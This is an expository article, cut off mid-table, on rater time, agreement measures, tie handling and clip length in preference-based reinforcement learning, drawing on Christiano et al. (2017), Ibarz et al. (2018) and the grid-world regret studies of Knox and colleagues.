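# Rater time, agreement and clip length when people compare video clips of agent behaviour

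## What raters are asked to do and how their answers are measured

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays a video game, on people's comparisons of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number at every time step, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as it can. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that rule, but people can often say which of two attempts looks better. In the preference-based method, a person watches two short videos and picks one, and a program searches for a reward function that would explain the picks.

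Human time is a large part of the cost, and human answers are noisy. Researchers have therefore measured how long a comparison takes, how often raters agree and how often they see no difference between clips. These figures are easy to misread without knowing exactly what the raters did and what researchers did with the answers.

### The feedback loop

Most studies follow the set-up in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The agent acts in its environment, and each run produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions the agent went through. A program cuts two segments from these trajectories, each some number of time steps long, and renders each segment as a clip. A rater, who may be a contractor, a crowd worker, a volunteer or one of the authors, watches both clips and gives one judgement, called a comparison. The researchers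 then fit a reward model, usually a neural network that predicts reward from a state and an action, to all the comparisons so far. The agent trains on the predicted reward, its behaviour changes, and its new trajectories supply the next clips.

The clips show whatever the agent can do at that point in training, and the program often picks the pairs for which the predictions of several copies of the reward model differ most. Because raters never see a fixed set of test pairs, any figure for their speed or agreement also depends on the agent's stage of training and the rule for choosing pairs. The same people might well produce different figures on pairs drawn at random.

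The four standard answers are "left is better", "right is better", "tie" and "can't tell". Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose "tie" when both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" when they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. For example, in a task where a cart balances a pole, contractors were told to choose "tie" if the pole had fallen in both clips and "can't tell" if a pole had left the screen.

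Other studies offer different answer options. The crowd platform described in *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) records left, right or equal for each comparison. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) had five volunteers compare clips of a simulated robot arm using the arrow keys. The volunteers could press the space bar for a tie, but were asked to avoid it so that every pair would yield a decision. How a tie is defined also matters. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which uses an AI model in place of the rater, allows ties only when two robot videos reach the same level of task completion, to keep uninformative ties out of the data. According to *SoliReward* (2025), a work on reward models for generated video, forced choices between similar clips add noise, and a tie option does not fully solve this because a standard threshold for "no difference" is hard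 to define.

### How each answer enters the loss

The link between answers and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores. Call the left segment A and the right segment B, and let R(A) and R(B) be the sums of the predicted reward over all time steps of each. The model gives the probability p that a rater prefers A:

p = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

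The formula depends only on the difference d = R(A) − R(B). At d = 0 it gives 50%, at d = 1 about 73%, and at d = 3 about 95%. The sum weighs every moment of the clip equally, so a stumble at the start counts as much as one at the end.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until these probabilities sit as close as possible to the answers. The measure of distance is the cross-entropy loss. Each comparison carries a label of two weights, one for A and one for B, and adds this term to the total:

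loss = −(weight of A) × log p − (weight of B) × log(1 − p)

The last column of the table shows the size of the term when d = 2, where the reward model predicts a fairly clear lead for the left segment (p = 0.88).

| Answer | Label | Term in the loss | Value at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0) | −log p | 0.13 |
| Right | (0, 1) | −log(1 − p) | 2.13 |
| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) | −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p) | 1.13 |
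| Can't tell | none | none | none |

A "left" answer pushes d up and a "right" answer pushes it down. A tie pulls d towards zero, since its term is smallest at p = 0.5. A tie therefore trains the reward model to give two stretches of behaviour the same total, even if they look different. A "can't tell" answer has no effect on d, because the pair never enters the database. When many raters judge the same pair, their answers must first be merged. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) took the majority answer and discarded a pair only if the majority had chosen "cannot tell", so the merged data don't show when a minority could not tell.

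To allow for slips, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which changes p to 0.9p + 0.05. One mistaken keypress can then add at most about 3 to the loss, so it distorts the fit much less. Without this assumption, a mistake on a pair with d = 10 would add about 10.

The label (0.5, 0.5) is a convenience more than a theory of ties, since the Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes. Counting a tie as half a win and half a loss breaks the model's statistical assumptions, as *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* points out, but can work well when the aim is only to estimate strengths. Rao and Kupper proposed a version with a proper third outcome in 1967. It multiplies the rival's term in the denominator by a number θ of at least 1:

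probability that A wins = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + θ × exp(R(B)))

The probability that B wins has the same form with the segments swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With θ = 2 and equal rewards, each of the three outcomes has probability one third. Ties become less likely as the gap in reward grows.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, used this version to work out the effect of a forced choice. If people see ties but can't report them and pick a side at random, a standard Bradley-Terry fit underestimates the differences in reward. By their formula, with θ = 2, a true difference of 1 comes out as about 0.90. They studied text from language models, and AI models supplied the tie labels in their experiments, so the size of the effect for video clips is unknown. The algebra still applies to clips, however, and it implies that the usual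 label for a tie, (0.5, 0.5), also shrinks the estimated differences. On average, that label has the same effect on the fit as a coin flip, but without the random noise.

### The measures

Seconds per comparison is the time a rater spends on one pair of clips, including watching, working out the situation and deciding. A figure from computer logs can leave out pauses, whereas dividing the length of a session by the number of answers includes them. Pairs that end in "can't tell" also take time but yield no label, so the time per usable label is somewhat longer than the time per comparison.

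The indifference rate is the share of comparisons that raters answer with a tie. It depends heavily on the answer options and instructions. It is zero if raters have no tie option, and an instruction like the one Cao and colleagues gave will lower it whatever clips the raters see.

Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same answer to the same pair. It depends on how many raters must agree. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that build interactive world models from video, all three raters agreed on the direction of preference in 31 of 81 comparisons, or 38%. Other studies report higher rates for two raters, but agreement among three is harder to reach. If three raters chose at random among three equally likely options, they would all agree on about 9 of the 81 comparisons.

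Self-consistency is how often a rater gives the same answer when shown the same pair again. The test in *Video2World* is a good template. Each rater saw one unannounced repeat at least eight questions after the original, with the left and right positions randomised again. Raters gave the same answer in 8 of 12 repeats, but with so few repeats the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 90%.

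The match rate is how often human answers agree with an outside standard. The standard is sometimes an expert but more often a synthetic labeller, a program that stands in for a rater and usually chooses the segment with the higher return (the sum of the true task reward). Some researchers instead use human answers as the standard. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026), for example, scores reward models against human comparisons of robot runs.

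Match rates depend on how ties are counted. A simple synthetic labeller records a tie only when two returns are exactly equal, which seldom happens on tasks with finely graded rewards, so almost every human tie counts as a mismatch. If 100 pairs produce 60 matches, 20 clear mismatches and 20 human ties, the match rate is 60% when ties count as wrong and 75% when they are excluded. This choice can also change rankings. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test of automatic video judges, VisionReward gave no preference on 21% of pairs. It ranks seventh among the judges when ties count as errors and second when they are excluded.

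### Why the measures can disagree

Statisticians distinguish reliability, whether repeated measurements give similar results, from validity, whether they measure the right thing. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, point out that validity is hard to assess without a reference standard. Inter-rater agreement and self-consistency measure reliability. The match rate is an attempt to measure validity, but it is limited by the quality of the reference standard used.

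Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong as measured by the task's reward. In one example from Cao and colleagues' robot study, most volunteers preferred the segment with the lower return, even though they could see both returns on the screen. A movement that scores well can look clumsy or indirect, and several people may see it the same way. Their preference is an error if the purpose is to check raters against a known reward, but if someone wants a robot that people like to watch, the problem is the written reward.

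Repeat tests have a similar limitation. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating items to catch answers that don't reflect a real preference. They also warn that a person who reads the question differently from the researcher can pass every repeat. Their examples concern language models, where one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean kind. With clips, a rater who always favoured smooth movement when the task was to move fast would have perfect self-consistency but a low match rate.

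A tie can also be the right answer. In many games points are rare, and two short clips often contain none, so their returns are equal and even a flawless synthetic labeller reports a tie. A high indifference rate may therefore be due more to the pairs than to inattentive raters. Correct ties can also be useful. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built synthetic labellers that declare a tie whenever two returns lie within a set distance of each other. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, agents did better with these labels than with labels that always named the segment with the higher return. No humans took part in that test, so it doesn't show how well people recognise a tie.

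### Fleiss' kappa

Some agreement comes from luck, and more of it when there are few answers to choose from. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

P is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, 1 means full agreement, and negative values are possible. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) explain how to compute both P and Pe in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*. P is the share of all possible pairs of raters who gave the same answer about a pair of clips, averaged over all pairs of clips. If seven of ten raters say left, one says right and two say tie, there are 45 pairs of raters, of which 21 agree on left and one agrees on tie. Agreement on that pair of clips is 22/45, or 49%, even though 70% of the raters chose the same side.

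For Pe, take the overall share of each answer across the whole study, square the shares and add them up. As an illustration with invented shares, let 40% of all answers be left, 40% right, 15% tie and 5% can't tell. Then

Pe = 0.40² + 0.40² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.345

and two raters who answered blindly in these proportions would agree on about a third of pairs. Turning the formula around gives P = Pe + kappa × (1 − Pe). A kappa of 0.1 then means that two randomly chosen raters agree on about 41% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.45 means about 64%. Those two kappas are close to the lowest and highest that Metcalf and colleagues report, so the invented shares give a feel for what such values mean in practice.

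The same 64% agreement would give a different kappa if the answer options, or how often raters chose each one, were different. With only left and right as options, chosen equally often, Pe rises to 0.5 and kappa falls to 0.28. With four options, but clips so similar that 80% of answers are ties and the rest split evenly between left and right, Pe is 0.66 and kappa drops just below zero. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the same effect in a related measure for two raters. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when nearly all the shared answers were "yes", and 0.77 after the authors rebalanced them to about half "yes" and half "no".

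The set of answers offered also changes P itself, because raters who would both have answered "tie" must pick a side when ties aren't allowed, and they will often pick different ones. Fleiss' kappa counts left against tie as the same disagreement as left against right, even though the first two answers are closer. Geijer and colleagues conclude that kappa values from different studies can be compared only in broad terms. For clip comparisons, a kappa from a study with four answers and one from a study with forced choices should not be ranked together. A reader can calculate the plain agreement rate with the formula above, but only if the study reports how often raters gave each answer.

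## The 2017 study that settled on clips of one to two seconds

An agent can need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game, far more than anyone could watch. Christiano and colleagues asked people about less than 1% of the agent's experience, and settled on clips of between one and two seconds for each comparison. Their paper is mainly about an algorithm, and the details about raters are scattered across the results, a footnote and an appendix. Other researchers have since used clips of similar length, so it matters how much evidence supported the choice.

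### Clips and instructions

The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds, or 25 time steps at 15 frames per second. Most raters were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. For two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one author gave the answers because time was short.

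The contractors followed a written description of good behaviour for each task rather than their own opinion. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was that the robot's centre moved to the right, and its height counted only if the two clips were roughly tied. For Reacher, an arm that tries to touch a target, a clip was worse if the arm was close for a while and far away for a while than if it stayed at a medium distance throughout.

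Contractors also had to judge only what they saw happen in the clip. In the games, this meant ignoring how many lives the agent had left and treating a clip that began just after the agent's death as average play. This rule fits the reward model, which scores only what happens in the segment. It probably also saves time, since raters don't have to guess what happens next. Later grid-world experiments address whether people really judge this way.

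Each of the four answers had its own arrow key. Before rating a game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. The time per comparison doesn't include this preparation. For the games but not the robots, the instructions discouraged answering "can't tell" unless the rater was truly confused.

Christiano and colleagues published no figures for agreement between contractors, for repeated pairs, or for the share of human answers that were ties. Speed is the only measure described earlier for which they gave numbers.

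### Three to five seconds per comparison

On average, contractors answered in 3 to 5 seconds, and the experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The robot tasks used 700 comparisons each and the Atari games 5,500. To fit 5,500 comparisons into five hours, the Atari raters must have averaged about 3.3 seconds each, near the fast end of the range. A footnote in the paper equates 5,000 labels with roughly five hours, or 3.6 seconds each.

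The robot figures are less consistent. Seven hundred comparisons in 30 minutes would mean 2.6 seconds each, slightly faster than the stated range, and the paper's introduction gives a minimum of 15 minutes instead of 30. The reported figures are all round numbers. Christiano and colleagues don't explain how they recorded the times, or whether they included time contractors spent waiting when the server ran out of clips.

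The contractors judged quickly, averaging 3.3 seconds per comparison. Two clips of 1.7 seconds take 3.4 seconds to play one after the other, so the contractors almost certainly watched both at once. That left them about a second and a half to decide and press a key.

The authors themselves rated the clips for some new behaviours that had no written reward function. They taught a robot called Hopper to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, which is under 4 seconds each. Another robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. These raters knew the system and had chosen the goal, so their speed is weak evidence of how fast a newcomer would be.

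According to the footnote, five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage costs about $36, and the computing for one Atari run costs about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit, because labelling no longer cost much more than computing.

### Why the clips were neither shorter nor longer

Christiano and colleagues tried to pick the shortest clips for which judging time grew roughly linearly with clip length. With shorter clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. Longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame.

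"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" has no curve or table showing how rating time varied with clip length, and it doesn't say which lengths were tried, on which tasks or with how many raters. The closest it comes to a test of clip length is an experiment that cut the segments to a single time step. Performance changed a great deal, and the researchers concluded that they would need significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames. But the experiment covered only the robot tasks, and all 700 labels for each run came from a synthetic labeller, a program that answers instantly and never misreads a frame. The experiment can therefore show that a comparison of segments gives more information than a comparison of frames, but not how long either takes a person.

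A simple model shows how the reported pattern leads to an intermediate clip length. Suppose that both clips play at once and a comparison takes a + L seconds, where L is the clip length and a is the fixed time needed to get oriented, decide and press a key. Suppose also that the information in an answer grows with the square root of L, so clips four times as long give twice as much information. If a is 1.6 seconds, comparing 1.7-second clips takes 3.3 seconds, which is consistent with the Atari calculation. In the table, one unit is the information from a comparison of 1.6-second clips.

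| Clip length (s) | Time per comparison (s) | Information per comparison | Information per second of clip | Information per minute of rater time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 8.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 15.0 |
| 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 18.8 |
| 6.4 | 8.0 | 2.00 | 0.31 | 15.0 |
| 25.6 | 27.2 | 4.00 | 0.16 | 8.8 |

The third column rises and the fourth falls, as Christiano and colleagues reported. The last column peaks at intermediate clip lengths. Raters spend nearly all their time on the overhead when clips are very short. With very long clips, they watch a lot of footage to give a single answer, and nobody can tell from the answer which moment decided it.

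In this model the best length equals the overhead only because information grows with the square root of L. If information grew with L to the power 0.3, the best length would be about 0.7 seconds, and with a power of 0.7 it would be about 3.7 seconds. The close match with the length chosen in 2017 is therefore not evidence for that length. The peak is flat enough that a clip four times too long or too short loses only a fifth of the information per minute, so the exact length hardly matters if the real curve is similar.

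The formula a + L is a straight line from the start, whereas the 2017 description suggests a bend, with judging time changing little at first and then growing with clip length. That would happen if raters worked out the scene while the clip was running, so that a comparison took either the overhead or the viewing time, whichever was longer. Up to the bend, a longer clip would give more information without taking more of the rater's time. Past it, time would grow in proportion to the footage while each extra frame added less information. The best length would be at the bend, whatever the shape of the information curve. The study's rule selects this length, so the rule is sensible if the study's observations were right.

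*RoboGaze* (2026) gives some idea of the overhead in a related task, marking events in generated robot videos. Annotators took five to six times as long on a minute-long clip as on a ten-second one. If their time were strictly proportional to clip length, the ratio would be six, so the fixed time per clip was small. However, the task was very different from a quick choice between two clips, because annotators replayed each clip to set boundaries to a tenth of a second and spent about twenty-four times the clip's running time on it.

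In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), raters watched two robot videos side by side and judged them on several criteria. This took less time per label than collecting one label per pair, because raters gave several answers after one viewing. Asking more questions about the same footage is therefore another way to spread the fixed time per pair over more labels, but if the criteria overlap, several answers about one pair are less useful than several answers about different pairs.

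### Whole trajectories before 2017

Earlier researchers had often asked for judgements of complete runs. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had an agent demonstrate one trajectory at a time, and an expert ranked it against the best one so far. A trajectory could last 1,000 time steps on a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. About fifteen rankings were enough to match a rival method that started from an expert's own demonstration.

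*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) used even longer demonstrations, of 3,000 steps for balancing a pole on a cart and up to 30,000 for riding a bicycle. On average, learning to balance the pole took two rankings and learning to ride the bicycle took fifteen. Users saw only the new demonstration and compared it with their memory of the best earlier one, which the researchers considered less demanding than watching two.

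These experiments used far fewer comparisons than the 5,500 in the Atari experiments, but the tasks were much simpler and a program emulated the expert. For the car, the program preferred whichever trajectory reached the top soonest or, if neither did, came closest to it. Unlike a person, it couldn't get bored or forget the first half of a long run. The 2014 paper warned that long demonstrations increase the chance of ranking errors, and noted that Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had used short ones in 2012 to reduce the burden on the expert.

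Short clips also narrow down which behaviour led to a rater's preference. Akrour and colleagues noted in 2012 that an expert may like or dislike a trajectory because of a few fragments of it. A ranking of two whole runs doesn't identify those fragments, so the learning program has to infer them from other rankings.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work with less than ten times as much human time. That would mean one comparison of whole trajectories takes more than ten times as long as one of short clips, or more than half a minute. They don't explain how they arrived at the estimate. It can't rest on the measured speed of human experts in the earlier benchmarks, because a program produced the rankings there.

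### Rater errors and the trouble with Qbert

Even if short clips save time, they may lower the quality of the answers. One way to check is to compare agents trained on human labels with agents trained on synthetic ones. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. The exception was Ant, a walking robot, where human labels did clearly better, apparently because the instructions gave priority to standing upright. On most of the Atari games, human labels did as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones, or 40% fewer. Each human result comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be luck.

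Christiano and colleagues offered three possible reasons for the shortfall in the games. Contractors may have made mistakes, different contractors working on the same run may have judged by different standards, or they may have worked at an uneven pace. An uneven pace can be a problem even when the judgements are sound, because labels that arrive in one burst all describe what the agent was doing at that moment, and the reward model learns little about other situations. The experiments did not separate the effects of these three factors.

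In Qbert, a character hops around a pyramid of blocks and changes their colour. With synthetic labels the agent eventually played almost as well as one trained on the real score, but with human labels it never got past the first level. They suspected this was because short clips of Qbert can be confusing and hard to evaluate, but they didn't test this with longer clips.

The 10% rate of random answers in the loss was also an assumption. A random choice between two clips is right half the time, so this rate implies 5% wrong answers on the easiest pairs. Christiano and colleagues published no measurement to support it.

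In a 2018 follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games with a mixture of comparisons and recordings of expert play. They kept the 25-step clips, the instruction to judge only what is visible and the 10% assumption, and their contractors had no experience with reinforcement learning. To convert labels into human effort, they used a rate of 750 labels per hour, or 4.8 seconds each, but they don't say whether they timed anyone to get this rate. It is almost 50% more time per label than the 3.3 seconds implied by the 2017 Atari figures, for clips of the same length. At 750 labels per hour, their full schedule of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours.

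Ibarz and colleagues observed mistakes in 5% to 10% of human answers. This doesn't confirm the 2017 assumption, which concerns pairs with an obvious winner, because the observed rate presumably includes close calls, where the Bradley-Terry model predicts errors anyway. They also don't define a mistake. If it means any answer that contradicts the game's score, a rater with a different idea of good play will appear careless.

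The contractors' judgements of good play differed from the games' scoring. In Pong and Breakout, they gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an explorer moves through dangerous rooms, they penalised deaths that the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive. In all three games, agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than those trained on synthetic labels.

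Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of carelessness by adding random errors to synthetic labels at various rates. Rates of 5% to 10% made little difference in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge. In most games, then, random mistakes probably explain little of the gap between human and synthetic labels, and raters' systematic preferences probably explain more. This may well be true of the 2017 experiments too, although different contractors rated those clips.

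In the follow-up, Ibarz and colleagues also compared the learned reward in Qbert with the true score over stretches of 25 steps, the length of a clip, and over 1,000 steps. Over the short stretches, the reward model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while the model trained on synthetic labels picked them up. Over the long stretches, both tracked the score well. So people seem to miss details in short Qbert clips, as Christiano and colleagues suspected. Yet the follow-up doesn't list Qbert among the games where human labels clearly did worse than synthetic ones. The follow-up's agents also learned from expert recordings, which may have made up for the missing detail.

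### Clip lengths in 2025 and 2026

Two studies from 2025 used clips about as long as those in the 2017 study. In *CLARIFY* (2025), the researchers themselves compared clips of 1.5 seconds (50 time steps) in tasks such as a robot arm turning a dial. In *STAIR* (2025), the researchers also did the comparisons, using clips of about one second (20 steps). They used clips of about two seconds when judging whether two clips showed the same stage of a task. Raters who already know a task need less time to understand a clip, so these lengths might not suit newcomers.

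Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, did vary the length systematically, but with simulated preferences. They assume that a rater judges both the visible behaviour and, imperfectly, how well things will go afterwards. For a fixed amount of footage, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating an agent's performance is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

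Here L is the segment length in steps, N the total number of steps the rater views, γ a discount factor just below 1, and ν the largest error in the rater's guess about the future. The first term grows with L because the same N steps make fewer segments when each is longer. The second term shrinks as L grows because the guess matters less when the rater sees more of the behaviour. In tests with a simulated cheetah robot and segments of 5 to 40 steps, the best length rose as N grew.

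This is a second argument for an intermediate length, and it doesn't depend on overhead, since Assmus and colleagues count only footage against the budget. Adding a fixed overhead per comparison would shift the best length upwards. It would also mean that no single length suits every project, because a larger budget justifies longer clips.

The clearest recent objection to such short clips from work with human raters is in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026). They let Hopper clips run for up to 200 steps because they found 50 too short to judge the behaviour properly. In the 2017 study, no robot clip had more than 60 steps. Step counts are an imperfect guide to duration, since 50 steps lasted 1.5 seconds in *CLARIFY* and about two in *STAIR*. The eight participants in the 2026 study also rated clips one at a time, so they may have needed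 to see more than people who compare two clips. Neither Kharyal and colleagues nor Christiano and colleagues give data to support their choice of clip length. None of these studies reports a test that recorded people's times and answers as they judged the same behaviour at several clip lengths.

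## What a short segment hides: the grid-world delivery studies

The contractors in the 2017 study had to judge only what happened in a clip. But a clip of one or two seconds often ends before the consequences of the behaviour appear, and people can often predict them. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022; journal version 2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied what people judge when nobody tells them to ignore the future, using a task simple enough for a computer to calculate the consequences of every move.

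### The delivery task and its raters

A van drives around a grid of ten by ten cells, one cell per move. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the run. Each move that doesn't end the run subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Coins stay in place, but at best they cancel the point lost by moving, so driving in circles never raises the score. Knox and colleagues wanted a task in which people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells.

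The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They had to be in the United States and have at least 100 completed jobs and a 99% approval rating. The instructions presented the points as dollars. Raters drove the van on several practice maps and then twice on the map used for the comparisons. Each rater then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. Raters could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

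Of the 143 participants, 58 scored too low on a test of the rules, and another 35 had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The researchers removed both groups, which left 50 raters and 1,812 comparisons of 1,245 different pairs. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well. Each pair received about one and a half answers on average, which is too few to learn much about agreement between raters.

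The delivery studies also give only a loose upper limit on judging time. The researchers paid raters $5, aiming for $15 an hour, so a typical session lasted about 20 minutes. If raters had spent all of that time on comparisons, each comparison would have taken 24 to 30 seconds, but the session also included the lessons and the test.

### Partial return and regret

Partial return is the sum of the true rewards inside a segment. It is what the standard Bradley-Terry formula assumes raters compare. Knox and colleagues proposed regret instead, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. In a task without chance events,

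regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the highest total the agent could still collect from a given position. A segment made only of optimal moves has a regret of 0, and every mistake adds to it. The formula for the rater's choice keeps its shape, with minus the regret in place of the summed reward:

probability of preferring A = exp(−regret(A)) / (exp(−regret(A)) + exp(−regret(B)))

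The main example is a simpler grid where the agent loses 1 point for every move until it reaches a goal. The agent makes two moves away from the goal in segment A and two moves towards it in segment B. Both segments have a partial return of −2. To work out the regret, suppose both start five moves from the goal, so V(start) is −5.

- Segment A ends seven moves from the goal, so V(end) is −7 and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.
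- Segment B ends three moves from the goal, so V(end) is −3 and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0.

Each wrong move loses 2 points, one for the move itself and one for undoing it. Knox (2024) shows the same values in conference talk slides. Raters judging by partial return would have no reason to prefer either segment, while raters judging by regret would choose B about 98% of the time. A synthetic labeller that compares returns would record a tie, so a person who sensibly picks B would lower the match rate.

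Partial return and regret sometimes predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe a car that is speeding towards a brick wall when the segment ends, and another that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it has lost no points yet, but the second has the lower regret.

### Which account fitted the answers

Knox and colleagues measured fit by cross-entropy loss on comparisons they had not used to fit the scale of the rewards. Lower is better, and giving each option a 50% chance scores 0.693. Partial return scored 0.620 and regret 0.573, so regret fit better, but neither fit closely. A loss of 0.573 is equivalent to giving each actual answer a probability of about 56%. Ties account for some of the loss, because each one has a loss of at least 0.693 however good the formula is.

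A more flexible formula, with separate weights for partial return and the values of the end and start positions, reached 0.548. With the weight of partial return set to 1, the end position got 0.94 and the start position −0.53. Under regret, these weights would be 1 and −1, and under partial return alone, both would be 0. So raters cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the points it collected on the way, but they adjusted for its starting position only about half as much as they would under regret.

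In another test, the change in position value still influenced the answers when the difference in partial return was held fixed. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 at both differences tested.

In the first round of data collection, which supplied 79% of the comparisons, the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two accounts disagree. The gap in loss might therefore be smaller on ordinary pairs.

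The data are also relevant to the 2017 assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Knox and colleagues added a random-answer rate to each formula and fitted it to the data, but it didn't improve the loss. They had already removed the raters who seemed inattentive or confused, so a project with looser screening might still need to allow for random answers.

Regret's better fit also helped with learning, especially when data were scarce. When the researchers split the human comparisons into sets of about 18 to 90, learning with regret produced near-optimal driving more often than learning with partial return. With several hundred comparisons or more, both methods worked.

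However, the partial-return result depended on pairs in which one segment ended the run early. Without those pairs, the van trained on partial return scored −12.7, compared with 0.999 for the van trained on regret, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1. This is because adding the same amount to the reward for every move doesn't change the difference in partial return between two segments of equal length. Comparing partial returns therefore can't show whether a van loses or earns 1 point per move, but a van that earns points for moving should never finish its delivery.

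### Longer segments, tested with synthetic labels

A longer segment shows more of the consequences of the agent's actions. If two segments start in the same position and both run to the end of the task, no later consequences are left out, so partial return and regret rank them the same way as long as chance plays no part.

Knox and colleagues tested segments of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 moves on 30 randomly generated delivery maps. For each length they created sets of 3 to 3,000 comparisons from random moves. A program that knew the true rewards generated all the labels, choosing between segments by partial return or by regret, either perfectly or with the random errors that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. They then fitted a reward function using the same measure that had produced the labels, and counted the maps on which it led to near-optimal driving.

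They summarised the results with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that equals 1 if every increase in segment length improves performance and averages 0 if length makes no difference. The table gives the mean tau over seven dataset sizes, based on lengths 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20.

| Labels based on | Random errors | Mean tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | No | 0.80 | 0.016 |
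| Partial return | Yes | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Regret | No | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| Regret | Yes | 0.47 | 0.016 |

Longer segments clearly helped when the labels followed partial return, though less so when the labels contained errors. When the labels followed regret, the benefit was small or absent, presumably because a regret label already reflects the future. Regret generally did better than partial return on short segments, but at 20 moves and without errors the two performed about equally well.

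No person judged the segments in this experiment, so it shows how longer segments affect learning but not how accurately people would judge them. It also held the number of comparisons constant rather than the rater's time. A comparison of 20-move segments covers 20 times as many moves as a comparison of single moves, so a person would presumably need longer to watch it.

### Changing what raters judge

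If raters judge by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, researchers can change either the algorithm or the way raters answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how raters answer. They compared three kinds of intervention with control groups, using the delivery task with segments of up to three moves.

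In the first experiment, 39 raters saw each segment's partial return on the screen, 43 saw its regret (labelled "opportunity cost"), and 42 controls saw neither. Each rater compared 35 to 50 pairs, answering "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers. This was only a proof of concept, because people running a real project don't know the true reward and so can't display these quantities.

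The second experiment trained raters to use one of the two accounts. Each of the three groups had ten raters, who compared 50 pairs each, and every group covered the same 500 pairs. Raters in the partial-return group learned to calculate the "score so far", and those in the regret group the "biggest possible final score". Both segments in a pair started in the same place, so the one with the higher possible final score also had the lower regret. After some practice without guidance, raters worked through an example and then judged two sets of six pairs with feedback on every answer. Between the sets, they learned what to ignore, which for partial return included paths that merely looked promising for the future.

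The third experiment changed only the question, with nine raters per group and 50 pairs each. The controls answered "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's answers matched those of a synthetic labeller that always follows the account in question. In each cell, the first figure is for the controls and the second is for the group the researchers steered towards that account. The row for a new task comes from a follow-up in the 2026 revision, in which raters trained on the delivery task and then judged a spaceship game with different rewards, again with ten people per group.

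| Intervention | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
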